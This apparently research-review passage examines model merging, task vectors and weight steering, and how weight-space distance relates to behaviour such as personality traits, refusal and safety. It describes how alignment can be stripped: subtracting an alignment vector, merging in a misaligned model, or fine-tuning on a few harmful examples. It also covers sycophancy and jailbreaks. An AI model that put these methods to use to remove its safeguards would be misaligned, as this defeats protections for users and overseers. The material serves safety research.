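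To measure the traits, they interviewed each model with the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for a high level | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned for a low level | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

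They then added each vector to the base model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0. Strength and trait score had a correlation above 0.9, and changing the strength could move agreeableness anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.9. At strengths below 1, the models scored between the base model and the fine-tune, and above 1 the trait became stronger than fine-tuning had made it. At strength 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals. At strength 2, it called the reader a pawn and threatened to discard them. Scores on a test of instruction following stayed stable throughout.

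The intermediate scores are better evidence than a correlation above 0.9 that these traits changed gradually. The correlation alone doesn't prove it, because a score that jumped once, halfway along the range, and was flat everywhere else would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with the strength.

Combining five traits in one model was less precise. Sun and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of high and low levels. They kept the strengths low because the model followed instructions less well when the strengths added up to more than 2. The average correlation between the intended and measured traits was 0.58 with plain addition and 0.65 when they first thinned the vectors with DARE. Describing the personality in the prompt gave 0.83.

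The traits were also less visible in the models' writing than in their interviews. When each model described itself in 300 words, the correlation between the intended traits and its language was 0.18 with plain addition and 0.30 with DARE. Both tests rely on what a model writes about itself, so they measure something closer to expressed values than to behavioural dispositions.

#### Why subtraction did not give the opposite trait

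Sun and colleagues also subtracted each vector from the base model. Subtracting the high-openness vector lowered openness from 4.24 to 2.28, as expected. In their figures, subtracting the vector for a low trait also lowered the score for all five traits, although they write that it raised the score. Subtracting the low-openness vector, for example, lowered openness to 3.44. The models had also begun to answer that, as an AI, they had no feelings.

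The likely reason is that the ten vectors overlap. The cosines of the angles between them were above 0.3, although a pair of vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. All ten fine-tunes had learned to chat as someone with a personality, in addition to learning a particular trait. A simple model of this divides each vector into a shared part c and a trait part d:

τ_high = c + d and τ_low = c − d

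If c and d are perpendicular and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.3, the shared part, c, makes up 65% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting τ_low from the base model adds −c + d. Adding d strengthens the trait, but removing c damages the ability to talk like a person. Averaging the two fine-tunes gives the base model plus c, because the opposite traits cancel and the shared ability remains.

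#### Moving a trait to another fine-tune

Personality vectors also work in other fine-tunes of the same model. Sun and colleagues trained one to role-play as Beethoven, and it scored 2.4 for extraversion. Merging in the high-extraversion vector raised the score to 3.9. Before the merge, when asked whether it was sometimes shy, the model answered that it was and had felt isolated as a child. After the merge, it denied being shy and called itself a genius.

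The vectors came from English dialogues but also affected fine-tunes made for other languages. The high-extraversion vector raised a Korean model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 and a Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. The low-extraversion vector lowered the scores only to 3.00 and 2.13.

This transfer suggests that siblings still share much of their internal machinery after fine-tuning. A comparison by Sun and colleagues supports this. When they prompted the base model to adopt a personality, its internal states closely matched those of the model fine-tuned for it, with cosine similarities above 0.90 in every layer. They conclude that the base model could already represent the traits and that the vectors mainly bring out some of them. If so, siblings can share the capacity for a range of personalities and differ in which one they show by default.

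### Weight steering

If two opposed fine-tunes share an unwanted part c, subtracting one from the other removes it. Weight steering does this. A developer trains one model θ⁺ to show a behaviour and another model θ⁻ to show its opposite, then adds the difference to the original model:

θ_new = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

In the simple model above, the difference is 2d, which contains only the trait. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tests the method on refusal. It trains one fine-tune to begin refusing and the other to begin complying, both with LoRA, and uses the difference between them to make models refuse harmful requests.

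Weight steering was less selective than its formula suggests. The researchers compared it with their own competing method, which changes only a small part of the network, and set both to refuse harmful requests equally often. Weight steering almost always refused significantly more harmless requests. The setup may have contributed to this, because the two fine-tunes learned only set phrases of refusal or compliance. The difference between their weights may therefore reflect a general readiness to refuse more than a judgement about which requests are harmful.

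Sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong, seems to depend on a very small part of the network. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël studied eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights and found that in ten of them the behaviour depended largely on the strongest direction in a single weight matrix. Shrinking that direction steadily reduced how often the model chose the user's wrong answer in a forced choice, and amplifying it induced sycophancy. Noël edited single models rather than merging them, but the original and edited models differ in how readily they defer to a user even though they share every weight outside one matrix.

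In these experiments, researchers chose a trait and trained or edited a model to change it. The results show that models with opposite traits can be close in weights to the same base model, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning produces such traits.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Instruction tuning by model developers is a less artificial case, because it changes many dispositions at once for practical reasons. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) mixed the weights of pretrained models with those of their official instruction-tuned versions. They mainly used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), but straight-line mixtures gave similar accuracy and calibration.

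They tested the safety of two models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A higher score on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, is safer. On WMDP, a higher score means the model has more knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The table also shows how often Gemma followed instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) on difficult exam questions.

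| Share of instruction-tuned weights | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | WMDP, Gemma | WMDP, Qwen | Instructions followed, Gemma | Calibration error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 19.4% | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 35.5% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 47.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 55.5% | 0.35 |
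| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 77.1% | 0.53 |

Mixing in 10% of the base model's weights lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, though the mixture still followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned model. Qwen's ToxiGen score fell by about 25 points at the same step and then stayed roughly flat. Toxicity therefore changed abruptly with the first 10% of base weights, while instruction following and overconfidence changed more gradually.

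The loss barrier is large when calculated from these safety scores. If safety changed in proportion to the weights, a mixture with 90% instruction-tuned weights would score 82.1 for Gemma and 80.6 for Qwen. The actual scores were 24 and 22 points lower. Yet Gemma's equal mixture answered 44.1% of the exam questions correctly, more than either original model. The two models can thus have a barrier between them in a disposition such as safety even when there is none in ability.

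The jump may partly come from the test. Gemma scored either 43.2 or 43.3 at every tested share from 0 to 0.5, which suggests that ToxiGen was not detecting differences between those models, as would happen if they gave the same answer to every item. A score that counts only the more likely of two answers can also jump when the underlying probability gradually passes 50%. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between right-or-wrong scores and probabilities.

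WMDP scores barely changed by comparison. WMDP measures a model's hazardous knowledge, not whether it complies with harmful requests, so the flat scores suggest that instruction tuning had left most of that knowledge in place.

Hu and colleagues' figures do not quite support their argument that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Most Qwen mixtures scored about two points below the base model on ToxiGen, and mixtures of both models scored up to 2.6 points higher than the base models on WMDP. These differences are small, but the arithmetic of merging does not guarantee that a mixture is at least as safe as its less safe parent.

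Extrapolating past the instruction-tuned model did much more damage, reducing the share of instructions followed from 75.4% at strength 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0. Personality vectors still worked at strength 2, possibly because fine-tuning on 10,000 dialogues changes a model much less than a company's full instruction tuning does.

### Does merging make models less safe?

Two results from 2024 on merging and safety seem to conflict. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues merged aligned models with a misaligned one. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that this can compromise safety. But *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) found that merging could improve both safety and general ability.

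Aakanksha and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere with 8 billion weights that had not been optimised for safety. They trained one copy only on safety data, another only on general data, and a third on a mixture that was 15% safety data. They merged the first two and compared the results with the third to find out whether merging specialised models works better than mixing their data. That is a different question from whether a merged model stays as safe as the safest model that went into it.

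They ran the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and again with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4 judged whether answers were harmful and whether they were better than Aya 23's. The figures are averages over six languages.

| Model | Harm reduction, supervised | Preferred to Aya 23, supervised | Harm reduction, DPO | Preferred to Aya 23, DPO |
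|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE+TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

The headline gains of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety come from different merges. The 8% gain came from the weighted average of supervised models, which was less safe than the model trained on mixed data. The 10% gain came from the TIES merge of DPO models, which did worse on general performance. SLERP improved both measures in both experiments, by 1 to 3 points in safety and 5 to 7 in general performance. With supervised fine-tuning, three of the four merging methods produced models that were less safe than the one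 trained on mixed data.

The averages also hide differences between languages. Merging DPO models worked worst in English, where the weighted average scored about 25 points below the mixed-data model on safety. GPT-4 judged both harm and quality in every language, so any systematic error in its judgments affects both measures.

The results are compatible because the two studies merged different kinds of models. Even the Aya sibling trained without safety data gave 41% fewer harmful answers than the base model, so Aakanksha and colleagues merged a safe model with a fairly safe one. Hammoud and colleagues included a misaligned model in their merge. In both cases, the parents' dispositions carried over into the merged model to some degree.

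Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, writing that Hammoud and colleagues found highly misaligned merges even when every parent was safe. This does not fit Hammoud and colleagues' use of a misaligned parent, or the phrase "one bad model" in their title. Roy, Patel and colleagues also write that the misaligned parent raised toxicity and the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) while leaving perplexity and task scores largely unchanged. If this is right, the aligned and misaligned models could merge well despite their opposite dispositions.

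### Refusal overwriting recognition

A misaligned parent does not always dominate the merged model's behavior. Choudhary and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other to refuse jailbreaks. Learning to grade harm had almost eliminated the first model's refusals, so the two had strongly opposed refusal behavior.

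| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE+TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The plain average of the two fine-tunes' weights refused almost as many jailbreaks as the refusal fine-tune but lost most of the ability to grade prompts. Scores halfway between the two fine-tunes would have been about 44% of jailbreaks refused and about 39% of prompts graded correctly. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.011), so they were not directly cancelling each other out.

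Choudhary and colleagues think the main reason is the difference in size. The refusal fine-tune had about 262,000 training examples and the grading fine-tune about 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES adds to the imbalance because it favours large changes. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

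To test this, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Grading accuracy was still at most 10.5% with plain averaging, SLERP or TIES. With DARE+TIES, it rose to 20.0%, while refusals fell to 29.2%. So the difference in size matters but cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is less clean because the new refusal model by itself refused 77% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the original. They suggest merging vectors scaled to equal lengths as a better test.

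Another possible explanation is that the two behaviours respond differently to being weakened. An equal average halves each vector, which may leave the refusal vector strong enough for nearly full refusal but the grading vector too weak for accurate grading. Testing each vector alone at half strength would separate this effect from interference between the two.

The merged models may also still recognise harm despite grading it poorly. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, but the original model scored only 0.3%, so a low score probably often means that a model gave no valid grade. A merged model that refused a harmful prompt instead of grading it would fail even if it had judged the harm correctly.

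### Protecting alignment during a merge

Several newer merging methods are designed to preserve safety. The simplest moves a fine-tuned model's weights back towards those it had before fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a safety-trained model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. Hu and colleagues also moved back towards an earlier model, but theirs was unaligned, and the merged model lost safety.

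MergeAlign, from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), combines the task vector of a model specialized in one field with that of a general instruction-tuned model. Its developers tested it in two fields and found that it made the specialized models safer without making them worse in their field. Song and Zheng point out that the same arithmetic can be misused, because subtracting an alignment vector from a safety-trained model can recover an unaligned version.

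SafeMERGE, a method by Djuhera and colleagues, is more selective. According to Roy and colleagues, it compares each layer of a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one and restores only the layers whose changes point too far away from the safety-trained model. They cite this as progress but object that such rules give no guarantee for future merges. They also cite a 2024 finding by Jain and colleagues that safety training makes a small, structured change to the weights, which diverts unsafe prompts towards refusal but barely alters how the model processes harmless ones. Part of the difficulty is that a merge could damage such a change without much effect on ordinary text.

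Their own method, AlignMerge, starts from an aligned model and chooses the change δ to its weights that minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_geo + λ_align · L_align + λ_bud · L_bud

L_geo keeps the merged model close to the experts, L_align penalises movement in directions that matter for alignment, and L_bud penalises any shortfall below a chosen alignment score. Distance here depends on how sensitive the outputs are to changes in each weight. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a model has two weights and the squared distance is 9δ₁² + δ₂². Changing the more sensitive first weight by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the squared distance, while the same change to the second adds 0.01.

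AlignMerge reports better alignment than earlier methods in five model families, with task performance equal to or better than that of the best expert. One measure, the Alignment Quality Index, rates how clearly safe and unsafe behaviour separate inside the network. The method also uses this index in its loss term L_bud, so an improvement in it is partly built in. The lower toxicity and the better ratings from a language-model judge are more independent evidence.

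## Does distance or direction in weight space track behaviour?

Most measures of closeness treat every weight alike, unlike the distance that AlignMerge uses. If such a measure tracked behaviour, an evaluator could learn something about the dispositions of two fine-tunes by comparing their weights, without running either model.

### Measures of closeness

The simplest measure is Euclidean (straight-line) distance. L1 distance uses the absolute sizes of the weight changes instead of their squares. Neither shows whether two fine-tunes moved away from the base model in the same direction.

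Suppose fine-tuning changes only two weights, by (0.3, 0) in sibling A, (0, 0.3) in sibling B and (1.2, 0) in sibling C. A is closer to B (0.42 units apart) than to C (0.90 units apart). But fine-tuning changed the same weight in the same direction in A and C, and the change in C was four times as large.

The cosine of the angle between two task vectors measures this. It is 1 for A and C, 0 for A and B, and −1 for task vectors that point in opposite directions. The angle between siblings' full weights is much less informative, because nearly all of the size of those weights comes from the base model. For example, if both of the base model's weights are 10, A's weights are (10.3, 10) and B's are (10, 10.3). The angle between A's and B's weights is under 2 degrees, although their task vectors are at right angles.

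Subspace overlap compares one weight matrix at a time. A matrix turns the numbers entering a layer into the numbers leaving it. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in which the matrix can push its output, from strongest to weakest. The strongest few hundred define a subspace, and researchers can calculate the angles between the subspaces of two models. For example, two planes that cross at 30 degrees share the line where they meet, so the angles between them are 0 and 30 degrees, with cosines of 1 and 0.87. If all the cosines are 1, the subspaces are identical. The version discussed below compares whole matrices, not just the changes to them, so it measures how far fine-tuning has rotated a matrix's main directions.

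### How little fine-tuning moves a model

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, compared BERT's attention matrices before and after fine-tuning on eight language tasks.

| Pair of models | L1 distance | Angle between full weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a fine-tune of it | 0.1 to 3.3 | 0.2° to 5° |
| Two networks with random weights | about 17 to 20 | 90° |
| BERT and a network with random weights | about 41 to 42 | 90° |

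The distance from the base model grew with the number of training steps. It was smallest for RTE, which took 234 steps, and largest for MNLI, which took nearly 37,000. So distance partly reflects the length of fine-tuning.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang also found good models much further away. They taught BERT a task by learning which weights to set to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Removing 1% to 40% of the weights this way caused little loss of performance, although most of the resulting models were quite far from the original in L1 distance. Two models can therefore have the same skill even if only one of them is close to the base model.

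### Clusters by dataset and task

The best evidence that position in weight space is informative comes from a study of direction. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36 datasets, using several seeds for each. They then clustered the task vectors by cosine similarity, without using any information about which dataset each model was trained on.

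For 12 general language datasets with 20 seeds each, the clusters matched the datasets for 98% of the models. In a second experiment, each model had learned one of three broader tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, identifying a text's topic, or recognising its sentiment. Three clusters matched these tasks for 90% of the models, so even models trained on different datasets for the same task had moved in similar directions.

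Euclidean distance produced no clear clusters. Gueta and colleagues think this is because weights grow during training regardless of the data, which puts models that trained for longer further away, like sibling C in the example. They also fine-tuned models on between 200 and 3,000 examples from each dataset. The task vectors still clustered by dataset, not by number of examples, so a little data was enough to set the direction.

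The style of the training text was harder to detect. Gueta and colleagues added models fine-tuned on tweets and grouped all the models into four clusters. The match for the tweet group scored only 30 out of 100, compared with 61 to 100 for the three tasks. The tweet datasets cover several tasks, including sentiment, so some of these models arguably belonged to two groups.

The clusters also depend on a shared base model. Fine-tunes of two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa clustered by version, regardless of what they learned in fine-tuning. Each version had its own regions for the same skills.

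#### Models made inside a cluster

Gueta and colleagues then asked whether the space between clustered models also contains good models. They averaged the fine-tunes in a group in random proportions and compared the losses of these mixtures with those of models outside the group. The table shows how often a randomly chosen model of one kind did at least as well as one of the other kind.

| Group | Fine-tunes against outside models | Mixtures against outside models | Mixtures against fine-tunes |
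|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on any sentence-inference dataset | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned on any general dataset | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

In the first two rows, each outside model was a single fine-tune on another dataset. The mixtures had an advantage besides their position in weight space, because an average of several models often performs better than the individual models, as in a model soup. Averages of outside models would have been a fairer comparison.

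The last row separates direction from distance better, because its outside models were copies of RoBERTa moved in random directions by the average distance the fine-tunes had moved. The fine-tunes usually beat these copies, so the direction of fine-tuning had improved general language ability in a way that a random move of the same length did not.

When Gueta and colleagues extended the line between two fine-tunes past either end, the loss soon rose steeply. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to leave models near the edge of a low-loss region.

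These results are more about what a network can do than what it does by default. To compare models that had learned different tasks, Gueta and colleagues froze each network and trained a new output layer for every test dataset, so a low loss means that the network's features contain the information needed for the task. But a network could have the information needed to recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

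Much of a model's behaviour also can't be predicted from the dataset it was fine-tuned on. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI would all get the same label in this kind of clustering, but they differed widely in how much they relied on shared words.

### Similar distances, different safety

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) directly compared changes in weights with changes in safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B on three small datasets: one of ordinary instructions, one of harmful examples, and one that was mostly ordinary with a few harmful examples. They then tested how often each model complied with harmful requests that were not in its training data.

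The original model complied with 0.24% of the requests and the ordinary fine-tune with 0.48%. The harmful fine-tune complied with 90.95%, and the mixed one with 90.48%, although only 20 of its 250 training examples were harmful.

| Pair of models | Difference in compliance (percentage points) | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original and ordinary | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
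| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The ordinary and harmful fine-tunes had moved equally far from the original model, but only the harmful one had lost its refusals. The mixed model was equally far from both fine-tunes, yet it behaved almost identically to the harmful one and very differently from the ordinary one. In the same experiments, the weights kept moving after validation performance had levelled off.

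The distances also allow a rough estimate of the angles between the task vectors, because the three sides of a triangle determine its angles. For the mixed and harmful models, this gives

cosine ≈ (0.13² + 0.11² − 0.16²) / (2 × 0.13 × 0.11) ≈ 0.12

The cosine is the same for the mixed and ordinary models because the three distances are the same. By this estimate, the angle between whole task vectors would not have identified the two unsafe models either. The estimate is crude because it treats rounded averages as exact lengths, and the margins of error of 0.01 to 0.02 could hide a real difference.

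The experiment covers one model and one trait, and Li and colleagues chose data that would change that trait, so it can't show how often ordinary siblings differ this much in safety. It does rule out the general claim that siblings at a similar distance from their base model are similarly safe.

### Which weights change

A change in the weights may also have almost no effect. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only a tiny share of the numbers in a LoRA correction, usually 10,000 or 50,000, chosen either at random or by gradient. One of their methods averages each number's gradient over sample maths problems, so a number ranks highly if its gradient consistently has the same sign across them.

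They then trained the models on maths with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500, a harder set.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.5% | 53.6% |
| Random choice | 9.8% | 55.2% |
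| Chosen by average gradient | 64.2% | 74.8% |
| The full LoRA correction | 62.8% | 74.6% |

The random choice failed even though the weights moved by similar amounts. Sehanobish and Lovering compared each model's 25 most likely words or word fragments at each point in a maths problem, before and after training. With randomly chosen numbers, these predictions hardly changed.

When the whole correction was trained, the numbers that the gradient methods would have chosen moved about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far as random ones (1.4 to 2.1 times in squared distance). This difference seems too small to explain why one choice worked and the other had almost no effect.

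A separate test supports the idea that some changes matter much more than others. Sehanobish and Lovering set part of each fully trained LoRA correction to zero. Accuracy fell faster when they zeroed the highest-ranked numbers than when they zeroed random ones. For the 7-billion-weight model on MATH-500, the gap reached 12.2 percentage points, more than half of the 21.6 points the whole correction added.

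Which weights were selected mattered much less in supervised fine-tuning, where a random selection nearly matched the full correction on most tests. Supervised training moves the weights in much the same direction at every step, so even a random selection of them moves consistently. In reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models, successive updates were often almost perpendicular, and most of the movement cancelled out. The sharp split between how far the weights move and how much behaviour changes may therefore not apply to sibling models made by supervised fine-tuning.

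### Random, worst-case and training directions

Another way to compare direction with distance is to keep the distance fixed and vary the direction, as Chen and colleagues did with several instruction-tuned language models. They added random noise to all the weights, searched for the most damaging change of the same total size, and followed directions that real fine-tuning had taken.

Adding random noise to the weights had no effect on the scores until the noise reached a certain size. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at its maximum of 1 with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 with noise of up to 0.0015. The coding score was more sensitive to noise, falling from 0.88 without noise to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical results.

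Chen and colleagues found the most damaging direction by repeatedly adjusting a weight change of fixed size to make the model worse. Moving the weights in that direction destroyed every capability at the smallest step they plotted.

Fine-tuning directions came between these extremes. Chen and colleagues scaled each one to the same length as the noise to compare their effects. Moving towards an official later version of Qwen2.5-7B had about the same effect as random noise. Scores dropped sooner when moving towards a fine-tune on Alpaca. Moving towards the harmful fine-tune weakened refusals but had almost no effect on other abilities.

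Adding noise of 0.001 per weight moves a model with 7 billion weights by about 84 units in total, and this did not lower Qwen's safety score. The harmful Llama fine-tune of Li and colleagues moved by only 0.13. The two papers studied different models and may not measure distance on the same scale, but a small movement can clearly do more damage than a large one.

#### What "over 90% of directions" means

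For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at noise of σ = 0.01, where σ is the typical change to each weight. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support this claim, because if only 90% of directions were safe, all 44 would pass less than 1% of the time.

The noise level of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. Along the direction that Chen and colleagues report in detail, safety was constant only up to 0.001. Elsewhere they use σ = 0.003 for the weaker claim that the average safety score under noise is at least 0.9. The evidence for a flat region followed by a collapse is stronger than the evidence for the region's exact width.

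Even if the figure is right, we can infer little from it about fine-tuning, because training doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on data similar to what the model has already seen, should in practice do no more damage than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. The similarity condition matters, because they also found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset, moved the model in a more damaging direction than random noise did.

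#### Unchanged scores and unchanged behaviour

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the flat regions appear in right-or-wrong scores but not in scores based on probabilities. Within these regions, the models often worded their answers differently but still reached the right result. A tendency that shows in wording, such as flattery, could therefore change without affecting right-or-wrong scores.

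The same distance from the base model can also mean a larger change in one family of siblings than in another. Among Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, the flat region was wider in larger models, and the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had one. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise in its weights, and it then tolerated more noise and lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning.

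### Rotated subspaces

The subspace measure comes from research on tracing a model's ancestry. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using three existing similarity measures and a new measure of how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. All four measures gave every pair below a score of at least 0.997 out of 1, while subspace overlap varied much more. Scores this high help identify a shared base model but can't distinguish its descendants.

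| Base model and its descendant | Overall size of weights | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 10% of Alpaca | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all of Alpaca | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official instruction-tuned version | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, official instruction-tuned version | 0.998 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, official instruction-tuned version | 0.998 | 0.632 |
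| Qwen3-4B, official reasoning version | 0.999 | 0.184 |

A score of 0.184 reflects only the worst matches, so it doesn't mean that training rotated most of the network. Chen, Shang and Liu take the 256 strongest directions in each matrix but score only the three that match worst. For each type of matrix, they then average the scores of the three worst layers. The cut-off at 256 could also exaggerate small changes, because if the 256th and 257th directions are almost equally strong, a slight change may swap them and make the score fall sharply.

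The subspace score also depends on the amount of training. In the Alpaca experiments, it fell steadily as Chen, Shang and Liu trained on more of the same dataset. The angles between task vectors in the RoBERTa experiments, by contrast, depended mainly on the kind of data. A low subspace score may therefore reflect a different kind of training or more of the same kind.

Chen, Shang and Liu partly controlled for this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with three post-training methods, PPO (a common form of reinforcement learning), DPO, and RAFT (which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers). PPO clearly rotated the query matrices, which help determine which earlier words the model attends to. RAFT rotated the feed-forward matrices more than the other methods, and DPO changed little anywhere. The key and value matrices, two other parts of attention, stayed close to their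 original directions under all three methods.

So the location of the rotation can help identify a model's training method. The experiment did not measure behaviour, so we don't know whether the location also tracks how the model behaves. It also compared each fine-tune only with the base model, so it doesn't show whether two siblings with the same overlap with the base rotated in the same direction.

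### Reading direction against sensitivity

The clustering and safety results are compatible. A task vector includes every weight change from fine-tuning, so its direction mostly reflects the bulk of the training, but a disposition can depend on a small part of that training. In the mixed Llama dataset, 8% of the examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals.

Suppose two siblings have task vectors of length 1 that are identical except along the direction that most affects refusal, where one has moved by +0.2 and the other by −0.2. The cosine between the vectors is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, so they are very similar, but they change refusal in opposite directions. Similarly, the personality vectors of Sun and colleagues overlapped even for opposite traits.

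A better measure would compare the task vector with the gradient of the behaviour in question, as the first-order formula does. Sehanobish and Lovering's results support this, since they used gradients to identify a small set of changes that could improve a model's maths.

However, an experiment by Li and colleagues shows that gradients can also mislead. They tried to trace a fine-tuned model's harmful answers to the harmful examples in its training data. One method picked the training example whose gradient best matched that of the harmful answer. On Llama-2, it picked a harmful example 95% of the time when half of the training data was harmful, but only 0.1% of the time when 8% was harmful, far below the 8% expected from a random choice. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, instead of gradients, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

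This failure doesn't refute the first-order approach, because tracing an answer to a single example is a different problem from predicting the effect of a whole task vector. Li and colleagues suggest several causes, including gradients that become unreliable as training converges. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator may learn more from what a network computes on relevant inputs than from its weights.

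Calculating the gradient of a disposition requires prompts that test for it, so an evaluator could simply run the fine-tuned model on those prompts instead. Comparing weights would save work mainly when screening many fine-tunes of the same base model, because the evaluator could calculate the gradient once on the base model and compare it with every task vector.

### Correlations with values

Of the six groups, only Li and colleagues compared the distance between fine-tunes with a difference in something like a value, and they had just three fine-tunes. None of the six studies tests whether, in a large set of ordinary siblings, pairs with a smaller distance, a higher cosine or more subspace overlap give more similar answers to survey questions or moral dilemmas. They also don't test whether these measures predict differences in flattery or in cheating on programming tasks, or how well the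 overlap between a task vector and a disposition's gradient predicts the change in that disposition after fine-tuning.

Training data affects both a fine-tune's position in weight space and its behaviour, so a simple correlation between the two would not be enough to answer the question. Fine-tunes trained on similar data would probably have similar task vectors and behave alike, so an evaluator might learn nothing from the weights that a description of the data would not reveal. A harder test would check whether weights predict differences in values between fine-tunes whose training data looks equally harmless.

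## Comparing the behaviour of siblings and of unrelated models

Researchers can also compare models by their behaviour. If a shared base model makes siblings behave alike, two siblings should agree more closely in tests than two models that only had similar training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 small language models.

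### Ancestry and refusal

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of pretraining text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. Each recipe has three base models with 1 billion weights. Each model came from its own pretraining run, whose seed set the random starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model twice on the same examples, in a different order each time. Some of the examples taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

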